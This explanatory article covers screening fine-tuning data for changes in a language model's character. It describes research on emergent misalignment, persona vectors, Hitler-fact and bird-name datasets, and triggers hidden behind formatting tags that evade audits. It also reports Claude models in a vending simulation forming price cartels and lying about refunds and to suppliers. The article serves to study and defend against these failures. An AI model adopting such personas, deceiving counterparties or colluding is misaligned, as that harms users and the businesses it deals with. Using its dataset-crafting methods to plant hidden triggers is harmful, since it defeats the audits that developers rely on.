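# Screening fine-tuning data for changes to a language model's character

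## How a training dataset can change a model's character

Screening fine-tuning data means checking a dataset before training to predict how it would change a language model's behaviour. The aim is to detect shifts in the model's general character, such as its honesty or readiness to flatter, whereas ordinary data checks look for errors, duplicates and harmful text. Data on one narrow subject can cause such a shift. Much of the interest in the problem dates from February 2025, when researchers reported that a model they had trained to write faulty code had also begun to praise Nazis and recommend violence.

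### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first, pretraining, is usually by far the largest. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous amount of general text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

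Those later stages are fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the simplest case, the dataset contains prompts with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce the text of those answers by predicting each next token. Preference training uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, to teach the model which whole answer is better. A developer can train a separate reward model on these pairs and optimise the language model against its scores, or adjust the language model on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). AI companies use both example answers and preference data to give their assistants a personality on purpose, and Lambert points out that the same methods can instil any trait, including bad ones.

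Organisations often fine-tune a finished model again for their own tasks, and many use LoRA because it takes less compute. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix and a rank of 32 (the width of the thin matrices), LoRA trains 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Training fewer numbers does not seem to limit what the model learns. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how far the habit spread to others. The relation between the rate of unsafe advice on the trained subject and the rate on other subjects was nearly the same under LoRA as under full fine-tuning.

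### What it means to call a direction a trait

Each layer of a model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text it processes. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and they have found that some traits correspond to directions in that space.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find such a direction. The experimenter writes one instruction that calls for a trait, such as sycophancy, and another that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model acts as judge and throws out answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour. The experimenter then averages the activations of the remaining answers within each group and subtracts:

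v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The result v is a persona direction, also called a "persona vector" in much of the literature. Here, a persona is a character with typical traits and manner that a model can express in its answers.

Calling v "sycophancy" implies two testable claims. First, the projection of an activation h onto v (its length along that direction) should be larger when the text is more sycophantic. Second, adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs (h ← h + αv, known as steering) should make the answers more sycophantic. Lambert describes steering at increasing strengths along a direction labelled "evil". At α = 0.5 the advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and harm, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

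The term "persona" deserves some caution because, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge, the field has no precise definition of it. Researchers rely on a description in ordinary language and a scoring rubric, and different ways of eliciting the same trait yield directions that capture different facets of it. The paper's main result is that usable persona directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining in the open model OLMo-3-7B, and directions taken from the base model still steered the finished assistant. This matters for screening because it suggests that fine-tuning works on characters the model could already represent.

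### The insecure-code experiment

The February 2025 finding came from Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit Truthful AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how they made what Betley called "a totally accidental finding" while studying whether models can describe habits picked up in training. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code and asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, and it answered 40 out of 100. They then asked it open-ended questions, about its wishes or what to do when bored, and some of the answers were alarming.

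In each of the dataset's 6,000 examples, a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and no warning. Nothing in the data mentions politics, violence or the place of AI in the world. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, researchers trained both OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Afterwards the models generated statements that AIs should enslave humans and advice to take large doses of sleeping pills to cure boredom. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data with only a narrow flaw.

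The well-known 20% rate of misaligned answers for GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked these questions after the fact because they brought out interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was about 6%. Without the insecure-code training, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers.

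The cause is clearer from the control datasets than from the headline rate. Training on the same requests with secure code in the answers produced no misalignment. The team also found none when they kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work, Evans (2025) also ruled out the explanation that the training had simply removed the model's safeguards, since the model still refused most harmful requests. The number and variety of examples mattered too, as training on 500 distinct examples had little effect.

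In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the educational control data and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. The innocent framing had tied the bad behaviour to a context rather than fully preventing it.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested twelve open models with the original LoRA settings. They counted a model as misaligned only if, in two separate runs, it behaved worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Two models met that standard, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large. Other data has a stronger effect. According to Quanta, models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers about 40% of the time. Still, the open-model result means that a dataset's effect depends on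 the model, so a prediction has to be about both the dataset and the target model, the model that someone intends to fine-tune on it.

Changes in character are also hard to measure. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, an online post from a student project, distinguishes a general change of persona from two patterns that resemble it. A model trained to give risky financial advice will do so, and it may also bring up finance in unrelated answers. Neither pattern shows a new character, but the usual judge prompt counts the second as emergent misalignment. When the students gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to discount both patterns, the measured rates fell. The same problem affects any evaluation of a screening method against measured outcomes.

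### The persona selection hypothesis

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, offers an explanation for why training a model on flawed code could lead it to admire dictators. Many researchers had already held some form of this explanation. To predict text written by and about people, a model has to learn during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains, forum users and robots in novels. Later training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. When a user talks to a chatbot, the model gives the answers it predicts the Assistant would give.

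On this view each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. For a prompt x and an answer y, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the pair will make the Assistant more like that character. The idea resembles Bayes' rule. For two candidate characters, one malicious and one honest, it would read:

new odds of malicious = old odds × P(y | x, malicious) / P(y | x, honest)

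A malicious programmer is much more likely than an honest one to slip a security hole into a beginner's code without mentioning it, so such code shifts the odds towards malice. If the user has asked for insecure code to use in a class, an honest tutor would supply it too, so the same code is almost no evidence of character. This fits the original result of the educational control. It also suggests how a dataset could pass a row-by-row inspection and still change a model's character, since slight shifts in the odds can add up over several thousand rows. Training only loosely resembles this arithmetic, though, and nobody can read the probabilities off a model directly.

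The formula doesn't explain why the model becomes malicious in general, since it could fit the insecure-code data just as well by being malicious only when it writes code. Evans argues that every example in the dataset supports general malice and none opposes it, so nothing in the data keeps the rest of the model's behaviour from changing. This explanation also predicts a different problem when the dataset includes harmless examples. Those examples count against general malice, so the model may learn to be malicious only in contexts like those of the harmful examples.

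Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this hypothesis in *The Assistant Axis*. They computed activation directions for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in three open models. The roles varied most along an axis from fantastical characters to professional ones, with the default Assistant at the professional extreme. In the one model whose base version they examined, nearly the same axes were present before post-training. They conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant's region of this space. The hypothesis remains in dispute. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete their account is, and Schreiber and Goldstein interpret their own results as the erosion of earlier alignment.

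The idea that a model infers a character from its training data is still useful for screening. It leads the reviewer to ask what sort of character would write this data, given these prompts, and whether the target model would draw the same inference, whereas a content filter checks whether a row is harmful or false. A human reader cannot answer that question for one class of data, in which a trait passes between models through text that never mentions it.

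### Why check before training

Testing a model after training, instead of screening the data, measures the dispositions of only one set of weights, and the next fine-tune produces another. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports an experiment on a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code brought its measured misalignment back to zero. This is encouraging for repair, but it also shows that a small amount of data can change a model's dispositions.

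*Lost in Refusal* (2026) advises developers to repeat the safety evaluation before they release a fine-tuned model, even when the fine-tuning is benign, and to run it in every language the model will support, including languages absent from the training data. The results may be hard to interpret. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning can either raise or lower a model's measured safety, depending on the benchmark and the evaluator.

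Tests after training can also miss misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But when they added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix. An auditor who did not know what was in the dataset would have had little reason to try that instruction.

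Some forecasting is possible once a model exists. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of a trait outside the training subject, p_out, follows from the rate within it, p_in, by roughly a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, and a and b are constants for each pair of subjects. Across five models, the fit was close (R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is perfect) for all 14 pairs in the main comparison. For a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. However, using the formula requires p_in, which can be measured only after the model has been trained.

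When an audit after training finds a problem, the developer has already paid for the training and must repair or discard the model. An earlier warning leaves cheaper options, such as dropping the dataset, rewriting its prompts or removing part of it. OpenAI's researchers hoped their methods could be used for "anticipating the alignment effects of particular fine-tuning datasets", among other things, and Evans ended his talk by asking whether anyone could predict such behaviour. A screen could help the auditor decide where to look, but the later audit would still be necessary.

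### Scoring a dataset, finding rows and naming a trait

People use "screening" for three tasks that need different methods. Scoring a dataset means predicting how much training on the whole dataset will change a particular trait, such as how sycophantic the model is. Finding the responsible examples means ranking them by how much each contributes to a change. Naming an unsuspected trait means predicting which trait will change without a list of candidates.

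Ranking examples by influence does not show how much the whole dataset will change a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. They then estimated each example's influence and retrained the model with a fifth of the data removed. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth hardly changed it. Yet training on only a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set. The examples can largely substitute for one another, so adding up their individual influences does not give the effect of the whole dataset.

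The rows that change a model's character are not simply the ones that look most harmful. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, a standard harmfulness classifier separated the halves almost perfectly. Influence scores separated them less well, but filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with the classifier. The most influential rows also differed from model to model. Paulo and colleagues computed their scores from a model that was already misaligned, so their method can help explain a change after training but can't by itself screen data beforehand.

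*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) ranks rows by their effect on a chosen direction in activation space, such as the one for "evil". The user doesn't have to find a single test answer that represents the trait, but must still choose the trait in advance, and much of what fine-tuning does would not be on anyone's list of traits to check. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as though it were the nineteenth century. A screen for malice, flattery and dishonesty could have scored that dataset correctly on all three traits without predicting this change.

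## Harmless-looking data that changed a model's character

The bird-name experiment comes from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley, Evans and colleagues. Their earlier insecure-code dataset contained real faults that a careful programmer could have found. In the new experiment, the researchers found that a model's character could change for the worse even when the training data had nothing wrong with it. Anthropic has since reported an unintended change in one of its own released models after training that sounds equally ordinary.

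### Old bird names and a dictator's tastes

A reader could not tell from any single row of the bird-name dataset that the model would take on a nineteenth-century character. The old bird names are harmless and were once correct, so a filter for harmful content would pass every row, and a fact-checker would at most mark the names as out of date.

The dataset as a whole is more conspicuous. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) present 6,575 datasets with unexpected effects and remark that an auditor would flag a list of bird names on sight because it looks engineered. But noticing that the list is odd doesn't tell the auditor what it will do to the model. The obvious guess would be that the model will get bird names wrong.

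Evans described another of the experiments in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The dataset consisted of 90 answers that Adolf Hitler might have given to questions about his life and tastes, such as his favourite soup or composer. The researchers took care to leave out anything political. After fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and supplied the name of Hitler's mother. Its answers to political questions expressed Hitler's attitudes, including a wish to reclaim territory for Germany.

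*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports how often such a model takes on the identity. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these facts and asked for its name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. After two passes through the data, 71% of the answers matched Hitler, and after five passes 99% did. The researchers then tried to restore the ordinary assistant by filling the prompt with typical assistant answers. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment in the model trained for two passes but only 14% in the model trained for five, so a forecast has to take account of the length of training as well as the data.

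### Why checking each row fails

Suppose a filter checks the 90 facts one row at a time. In the first row, the speaker likes Wagner. Evans points out that many people who like Wagner are not Hitler, and the filter correctly passes the row. In the next row, the speaker names a favourite soup, and the filter passes that as harmless too. The filter judges every row correctly but cannot detect that all 90 facts are true of Hitler, because it never compares rows.

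Harmless facts can identify a person when combined. If each fact is true of one person in ten and the facts are independent, about ten facts are enough to pick one person out of ten billion. With 90 facts, each could be true of three people in four and the set would still probably fit nobody else. Real biographical facts are not independent (someone born in Austria is more likely to speak German), so it takes more of them to identify someone.

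The odds formula from the persona selection hypothesis gives the same result when applied to many rows. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds of Hitler = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Hitler) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Assistant)]

Each row contributes one small term, and on this account the model's behaviour depends on the total. A harmfulness filter does not measure these terms. A filter that measured them but judged each row separately would need a threshold low enough to reject a row expressing a liking for Wagner, which would also make it reject a great deal of ordinary text.

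Berczi and colleagues also put varying numbers of the facts into a model's prompt, without any training, to see how their effect added up. In the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers that matched Hitler followed an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% at about six facts and nearly 100% by fifteen. The model's alignment score also fell, from about 92 out of 100 to about 53 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to about 74 on a broader set of 38. We would expect an S-shaped curve if each fact adds a roughly constant amount to the log odds, although a prompt is only a stand-in for training.

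The notes to Qureshi's interview describe the Hitler data as able to pass "even a very thorough safety audit". Evans was more measured in the interview itself. His argument was against filters that examine each example, and he granted that a person who looked over the facts might guess that they described Hitler, because he is so famous. He expected identifying the person to be harder with obscure figures whom the model knows and the auditor does not. His team had obtained a similar effect with US presidents, including some of the earliest, who appear far less often in pretraining data.

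An auditor who read all 90 facts together and asked whose life they described would therefore have a good chance of catching this dataset. The chance falls when the facts are scattered through a larger dataset. If 90 of 9,000 rows were such facts, a random sample of 100 rows would contain about one.

Mixing in other data can also hide the result, as it did with insecure code. Berczi and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4.1 on the 90 facts, marked with a formatting tag, together with ordinary answers the model had written. They designed the mix so that the model would remain the usual assistant without the tag. When a question carried the tag, about 60% of the answers matched Hitler.

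### Ordinary advice with a consistent slant

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used material that a company would be more likely to train on than a dictator's biography. They trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about subjects such as economics, music, food safety and workplace policy. Claude Opus 4 wrote most of the answers. The researchers reviewed these by hand to make sure they stayed on topic and, apart from one deliberately pseudoscientific set, were factually defensible. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening for fine-tuning.

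The economics experiment used two sets of answers to the same 200 questions, one right-leaning and one left-leaning, both in dry academic prose. Training on the right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and training on the left-leaning answers produced a matching shift to the left. Since the two sets had the same questions and style, the slant of the answers must explain the direction of the shift. The effect also appeared in some everyday subjects, such as planning a holiday, but not in every subject tested.

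Some answers were far from anything in the data. When the researchers asked the right-leaning model what it thought about Black people, it attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. When they asked the left-leaning model to make the best case for violent revolution, it argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it.

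These extreme answers are harder to interpret than the general shift. On 85 prompts intended to draw out hard-right views, the average extremity score (from 0 to 1) was 0.09 for the original GPT-4.1, 0.28 for the right-leaning economics model, and 0.65 for a model trained only to prefer certain music, mostly country. But the economics model also scored higher than the original on prompts intended to draw out hard-left views, at 0.31 compared with 0.11. Part of the increase may therefore be a non-political change in character, a greater readiness to follow leading questions in either direction.

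Row-by-row review fails here for the same reason as with the Hitler facts. Arguing for free-market solutions and liking country music are both normal, and a reviewer who rejected rows for opinions or tastes like these would have little data left. The reviewer would have to notice that 200 answers lean the same way, and then judge how far the lean will spread.

Checking facts would not catch these changes either. For one dataset, Graham and colleagues rewrote scientifically accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers scored 0.58 for pushing back on prompts from users with dangerous delusions, down from 0.74 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the original model instead on marketing copy for food supplements lowered the score to 0.59, even though every claim in the copy had research support.

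Both groups also put examples from their datasets into the prompt of the model before fine-tuning, to see how its answers changed. This could serve as a way to check a whole dataset without fine-tuning the model. Graham and colleagues found that five examples were enough to show the direction of the shift but only a fraction of its size. Berczi and colleagues got a strong response from the Hitler facts and essentially none from the bird names, even with 90 examples in the prompt. They suggest that bird names correspond less closely to a single coherent character that the model knows from pretraining. A reviewer who relied on this check would have caught the Hitler dataset but approved the bird names.

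### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Researchers built all of these datasets as experiments, but Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) describes a case from production. Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents (other AI agents that try to cheat or manipulate it). The company found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed the training for Opus 4.8.

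The disclosure takes up a few sentences in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs. The model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage stock and set prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some of the suppliers are adversarial, and the headline score is an average over five runs.

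Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that recent Claude models in the simulation had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and did neither of the other two things. When it declined to collude, it tended to cite the risk of punishment in its reasoning, whereas an older model, Sonnet 4.5, had appealed to ethics.

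The improvement fits Anthropic's explanation but does not establish it, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in more than this one part of their training. Andon Labs had also seen the deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6 and in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic does not say in this passage whether either had received the same training, and it claims only that the training contributed.

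Anthropic does not say when it discovered the problem, or whether this was before or after it released Opus 4.7. It had acted on the problem by late May, when it released Opus 4.8, about six weeks after Opus 4.7. Ye and colleagues write that a business-skills dataset "was found to increase dishonesty after deployment", and that the data looked like ordinary training data. Anthropic's account does not describe the data or place the discovery after deployment.

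The business training may not have used a dataset. Anthropic mentions the case as an example of how it monitors "training environments", which usually means tasks in which a model acts and receives a reward. If the training took that form, there may have been no fixed set of answers to screen beforehand.

The removal had a cost in the simulated business:

| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
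|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Anthropic attributes the decline to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated.

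Some of the loss probably has a different cause, because the removed training cannot explain why the same model did so much worse at the Max setting than at High. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At Max it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High, so it had to condense its working record more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result.

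Opus 4.8 did not become worse at office work in general either. Its score rose from 51.5% to 53.9% on a test of financial research, and from 9.9% to 15.5% on a test of business workflows across many applications. It seems to have become worse mainly at dealing with parties who bargain or cheat.

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 to some prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read. Anthropic does not link this weakness to the removed training, but the commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that removing the training also caused it, because a model with less practice against adversarial agents should be easier to trick.

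thezvi also argues that keeping a model naive about deception cannot work for long, because it needs to recognise dishonest tactics without adopting them. A developer who drops a dataset on a screen's warning faces the same difficulty, since the data may also teach something the model needs.

Anthropic said in May that it was working on training to improve the model's business ability while keeping its behaviour ethical. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published that June, reports that some of the old conduct had returned. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer, and in a separate set of business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the later Claude Opus 5 earned the highest average balance,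 $11,182, in a contest where the competing models coordinated prices. Neither account establishes whether Anthropic had brought the business training back.

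## Measuring a dataset against persona directions

Persona directions help an auditor estimate, before training, how far a dataset will move a particular model. A reviewer who only reads the data might notice that 200 economics answers lean the same way, but would have to guess at their effect on the model. The auditor runs the dataset's answers through the target model, measures how strongly the activations express a trait such as sycophancy, and compares the result with the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same prompts. Kowal and colleagues attribute the method to the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced persona vectors.

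### Building the direction

A persona direction is the difference between two average activations, so what it measures depends on the answers that go into each average. For each trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked 20 questions under five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers. One question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and one qualifying answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

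A judge model then scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. In *Persona Matters* (2026), the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and an answer needed at least 50 on both scales to be kept. The filter matters because models do not always follow the instruction. If a third of the answers written under the "evil" instruction were kind, they would pull the two averages together. Incoherent answers would add a difference unrelated to the trait.

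The experimenter picks a layer, since each one yields a different direction, and averages each remaining answer's token activations at that layer into a single activation. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model, where earlier work had found steering most effective.

Because both groups answer the same questions, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, such as subject and language. Features that tend to accompany the trait remain, so if a model's sycophantic answers are also longer and more excited, the direction will partly measure length and excitement.

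### The projection difference

Let v̂ be the direction scaled to length one, and let a(x, y) be the average activation over the tokens of answer y to prompt x. The projection of that answer is the dot product a(x, y) · v̂. For a dataset of N prompts xᵢ with answers yᵢ, where the target model's own answer to each prompt is yᵢ′, the projection difference is:

ΔP = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v̂

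A positive value means the dataset's answers express the trait more strongly than the model's own answers, so training should strengthen the trait in the model. If the value is negative, training should weaken it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose sycophantic answers have an average activation of (5, 2, 4) and other answers have an average of (3, 1, 2). The difference is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, so v̂ = (2, 1, 2)/3. The dataset has two rows. In one, a user gives the wrong date for a battle and the answer confirms it. In the other, a user asks for a birthday toast and the answer is full of praise.

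| Prompt | Dataset answer | Projection | Model's own answer | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | (4, 1, 3) | 5 | (1, 1, 3) | 3 | 2 |
| Birthday toast | (5, 2, 3) | 6 | (4, 4, 3) | 6 | 0 |

The projection difference for the dataset is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and all of it comes from the row with the wrong date. The toast adds nothing because the model would have written a flattering toast anyway, so training on this one should not make it more sycophantic. Without the subtraction, the toast would look more sycophantic than the wrong date, at 6 compared with 5. A dataset of only toasts would have a high average projection but a projection difference near zero.

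The subtraction adds time because the target model has to generate an answer to every prompt. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds to compute projection differences for 1,000 examples, compared with 57 seconds for plain projections. At those rates, a million rows would take about 39 hours with projection differences and 16 hours with plain projections.

Averaging over the dataset can reveal slants too slight for a row-by-row filter to catch. Suppose the difference is 0.1 on average but varies from row to row with a standard deviation of 1, so no single row stands out. But over 10,000 rows, the standard error of the mean is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which puts the slant ten standard errors from zero. With 200 rows, as in the economics sets, the standard error is 0.07, and the same slant could easily be chance.

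This averaging resembles the sum of log odds in the persona selection account. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) interprets an answer's projection as an estimate of the log odds that the answer expresses a concept. Many small projections in the same direction would then add up roughly as many small pieces of evidence about a character do.

Kowal and colleagues also derive the projection difference from influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change a model's behaviour. If we ignore the curvature of the training loss, an example's effect on the trait is roughly v · Mg, where g is the push that the example exerts on the activations during training, and the matrix M describes how a push on the training prompt carries over to another prompt. The derivation then replaces g with the gap between the dataset's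 answer and the model's own and drops M, which gives the projection difference.

Dropping M means assuming that a row changes the model equally on every prompt, which is often false. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations, and the models misbehaved mainly when a question resembled the training data. A projection difference might show that such a dataset pushes a model towards malice, but not which prompts will elicit it.

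Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or misaligned opinions. Removing the highest-scoring rows and retraining reduced the trait substantially in every setting. Their own Concept Influence method did best and took about 20 minutes per 1,000 examples, but the projection scores need less compute and often matched standard influence functions. The experiments tested how well the scores rank rows within a dataset, which is easier than predicting how much the whole dataset will change a model.

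### Ranking ordinary data by compliance

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the projection difference to this problem in *DataShield*. The trait is compliance, which is narrower than a persona, but they built its direction in the same way.

To see what fine-tuning on harmless data changes inside a model, the researchers first built one direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and another from answers that comply and answers that refuse. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's activations on harmful prompts had moved much further along the compliance direction than along the harmfulness direction, and harmful prompts remained easy to distinguish from harmless ones. The model could apparently still distinguish harmful requests but had become more likely to comply with them.

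The compliance direction comes from 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. It is the mean activation over the harmful answers minus the mean over the refusals. To choose a layer, Zhang and colleagues measure how cleanly the direction separates the two groups at each one:

layer score = between-group spread / (between-group spread + within-group spread)

The highest score fell at layer 14 in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and at layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B.

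Each row of the dataset then gets its own projection difference along the compliance direction. To avoid generating an answer to every prompt, the researchers use a cheaper estimate. In place of the model's own answer, they take the activation h at the last token of the prompt, the point from which the model would begin to answer:

score(x, y) = [a(x, y) − h(last token of x)] · v̂

One pass over each row gives both terms. Scoring 10,000 rows took half an hour on one GPU, compared with 3.5 and 6.5 hours for two methods that use gradients.

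To support the estimate, Zhang and colleagues report that in all three models, the average score of a set of answers had a correlation above 0.9 with GPT-4's rating of how compliant those answers were. The test was fairly easy, because it contrasted acceptances with refusals, and for two of the seven data sources the answers were stock phrases such as "Sure! Allow me to". It also compared the estimate with GPT-4's ratings rather than with the full projection difference, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using the estimate.

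The main experiment is more convincing because it measures what happens after training. The researchers ranked the rows of Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 highest-scoring rows and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-scoring rows. They then sent the models harmful requests and counted how often the answers were harmful, a measure known as the attack success rate. These are the results on one of the three benchmarks, DirectHarm4:

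| Target model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Random 1,000 rows | Highest 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 36.75% | 63.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 37.00% | 91.00% | 2.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 26.25% | 47.00% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 21.50% | 84.75% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 26.25% | 45.50% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 26.75% | 83.50% | 10.20% |

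Training on the highest-scoring rows did more damage than training on random rows in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test across the three benchmarks. Training on the lowest-scoring rows left the model safer than it was before fine-tuning in 16 of the 18. In the other two, Qwen2.5 became slightly less safe after training on Dolly.

A content classifier separated the data much less well. The researchers ranked Dolly with Llama Guard, a model that rates text as safe or unsafe. Llama 3's attack success rate was 82.5% after training on the 1,000 rows rated most likely to be unsafe, and 66.75% after training on the 1,000 rated least likely.

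Some of DataShield's comparisons with other methods appear to contain errors. For the SEAL method, the results for the highest and lowest rows are identical in 16 of 18 cases. In a later experiment, two lines of results for Qwen2.5 repeat figures listed for Llama 3. These problems don't affect the contrast between DataShield's highest and lowest rows, but they weaken the claim that it outperforms the alternatives.

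It is also unclear how much of the contrast depends on the direction itself. The high-scoring rows in Dolly had longer answers and came more often from open-ended categories such as brainstorming. They included a request for views on parenting and a question about how to fake a fever to skip school. Low-scoring rows tended to be classification or extraction tasks, including a question about whether cats have wings. Ranking rows by length or category alone might have found many of the same rows, but the comparison included no such method. Paulo and colleagues found length a poor guide to which examples of bad advice had the most influence, but all their examples were of one kind.

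A developer cannot tell from the scores alone how much data to remove. In another test, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 rows from each collection, removed the highest-scoring fifth and trained on the rest. For Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, this lowered the attack success rate from 61.75% to 32.5%. For Llama 3 on Dolly, it lowered the rate only from 79% to 60%, and the model's rate before any fine-tuning was 12.75%. A developer can also keep the data and change how the model learns from it, as Bhalla and colleagues do.

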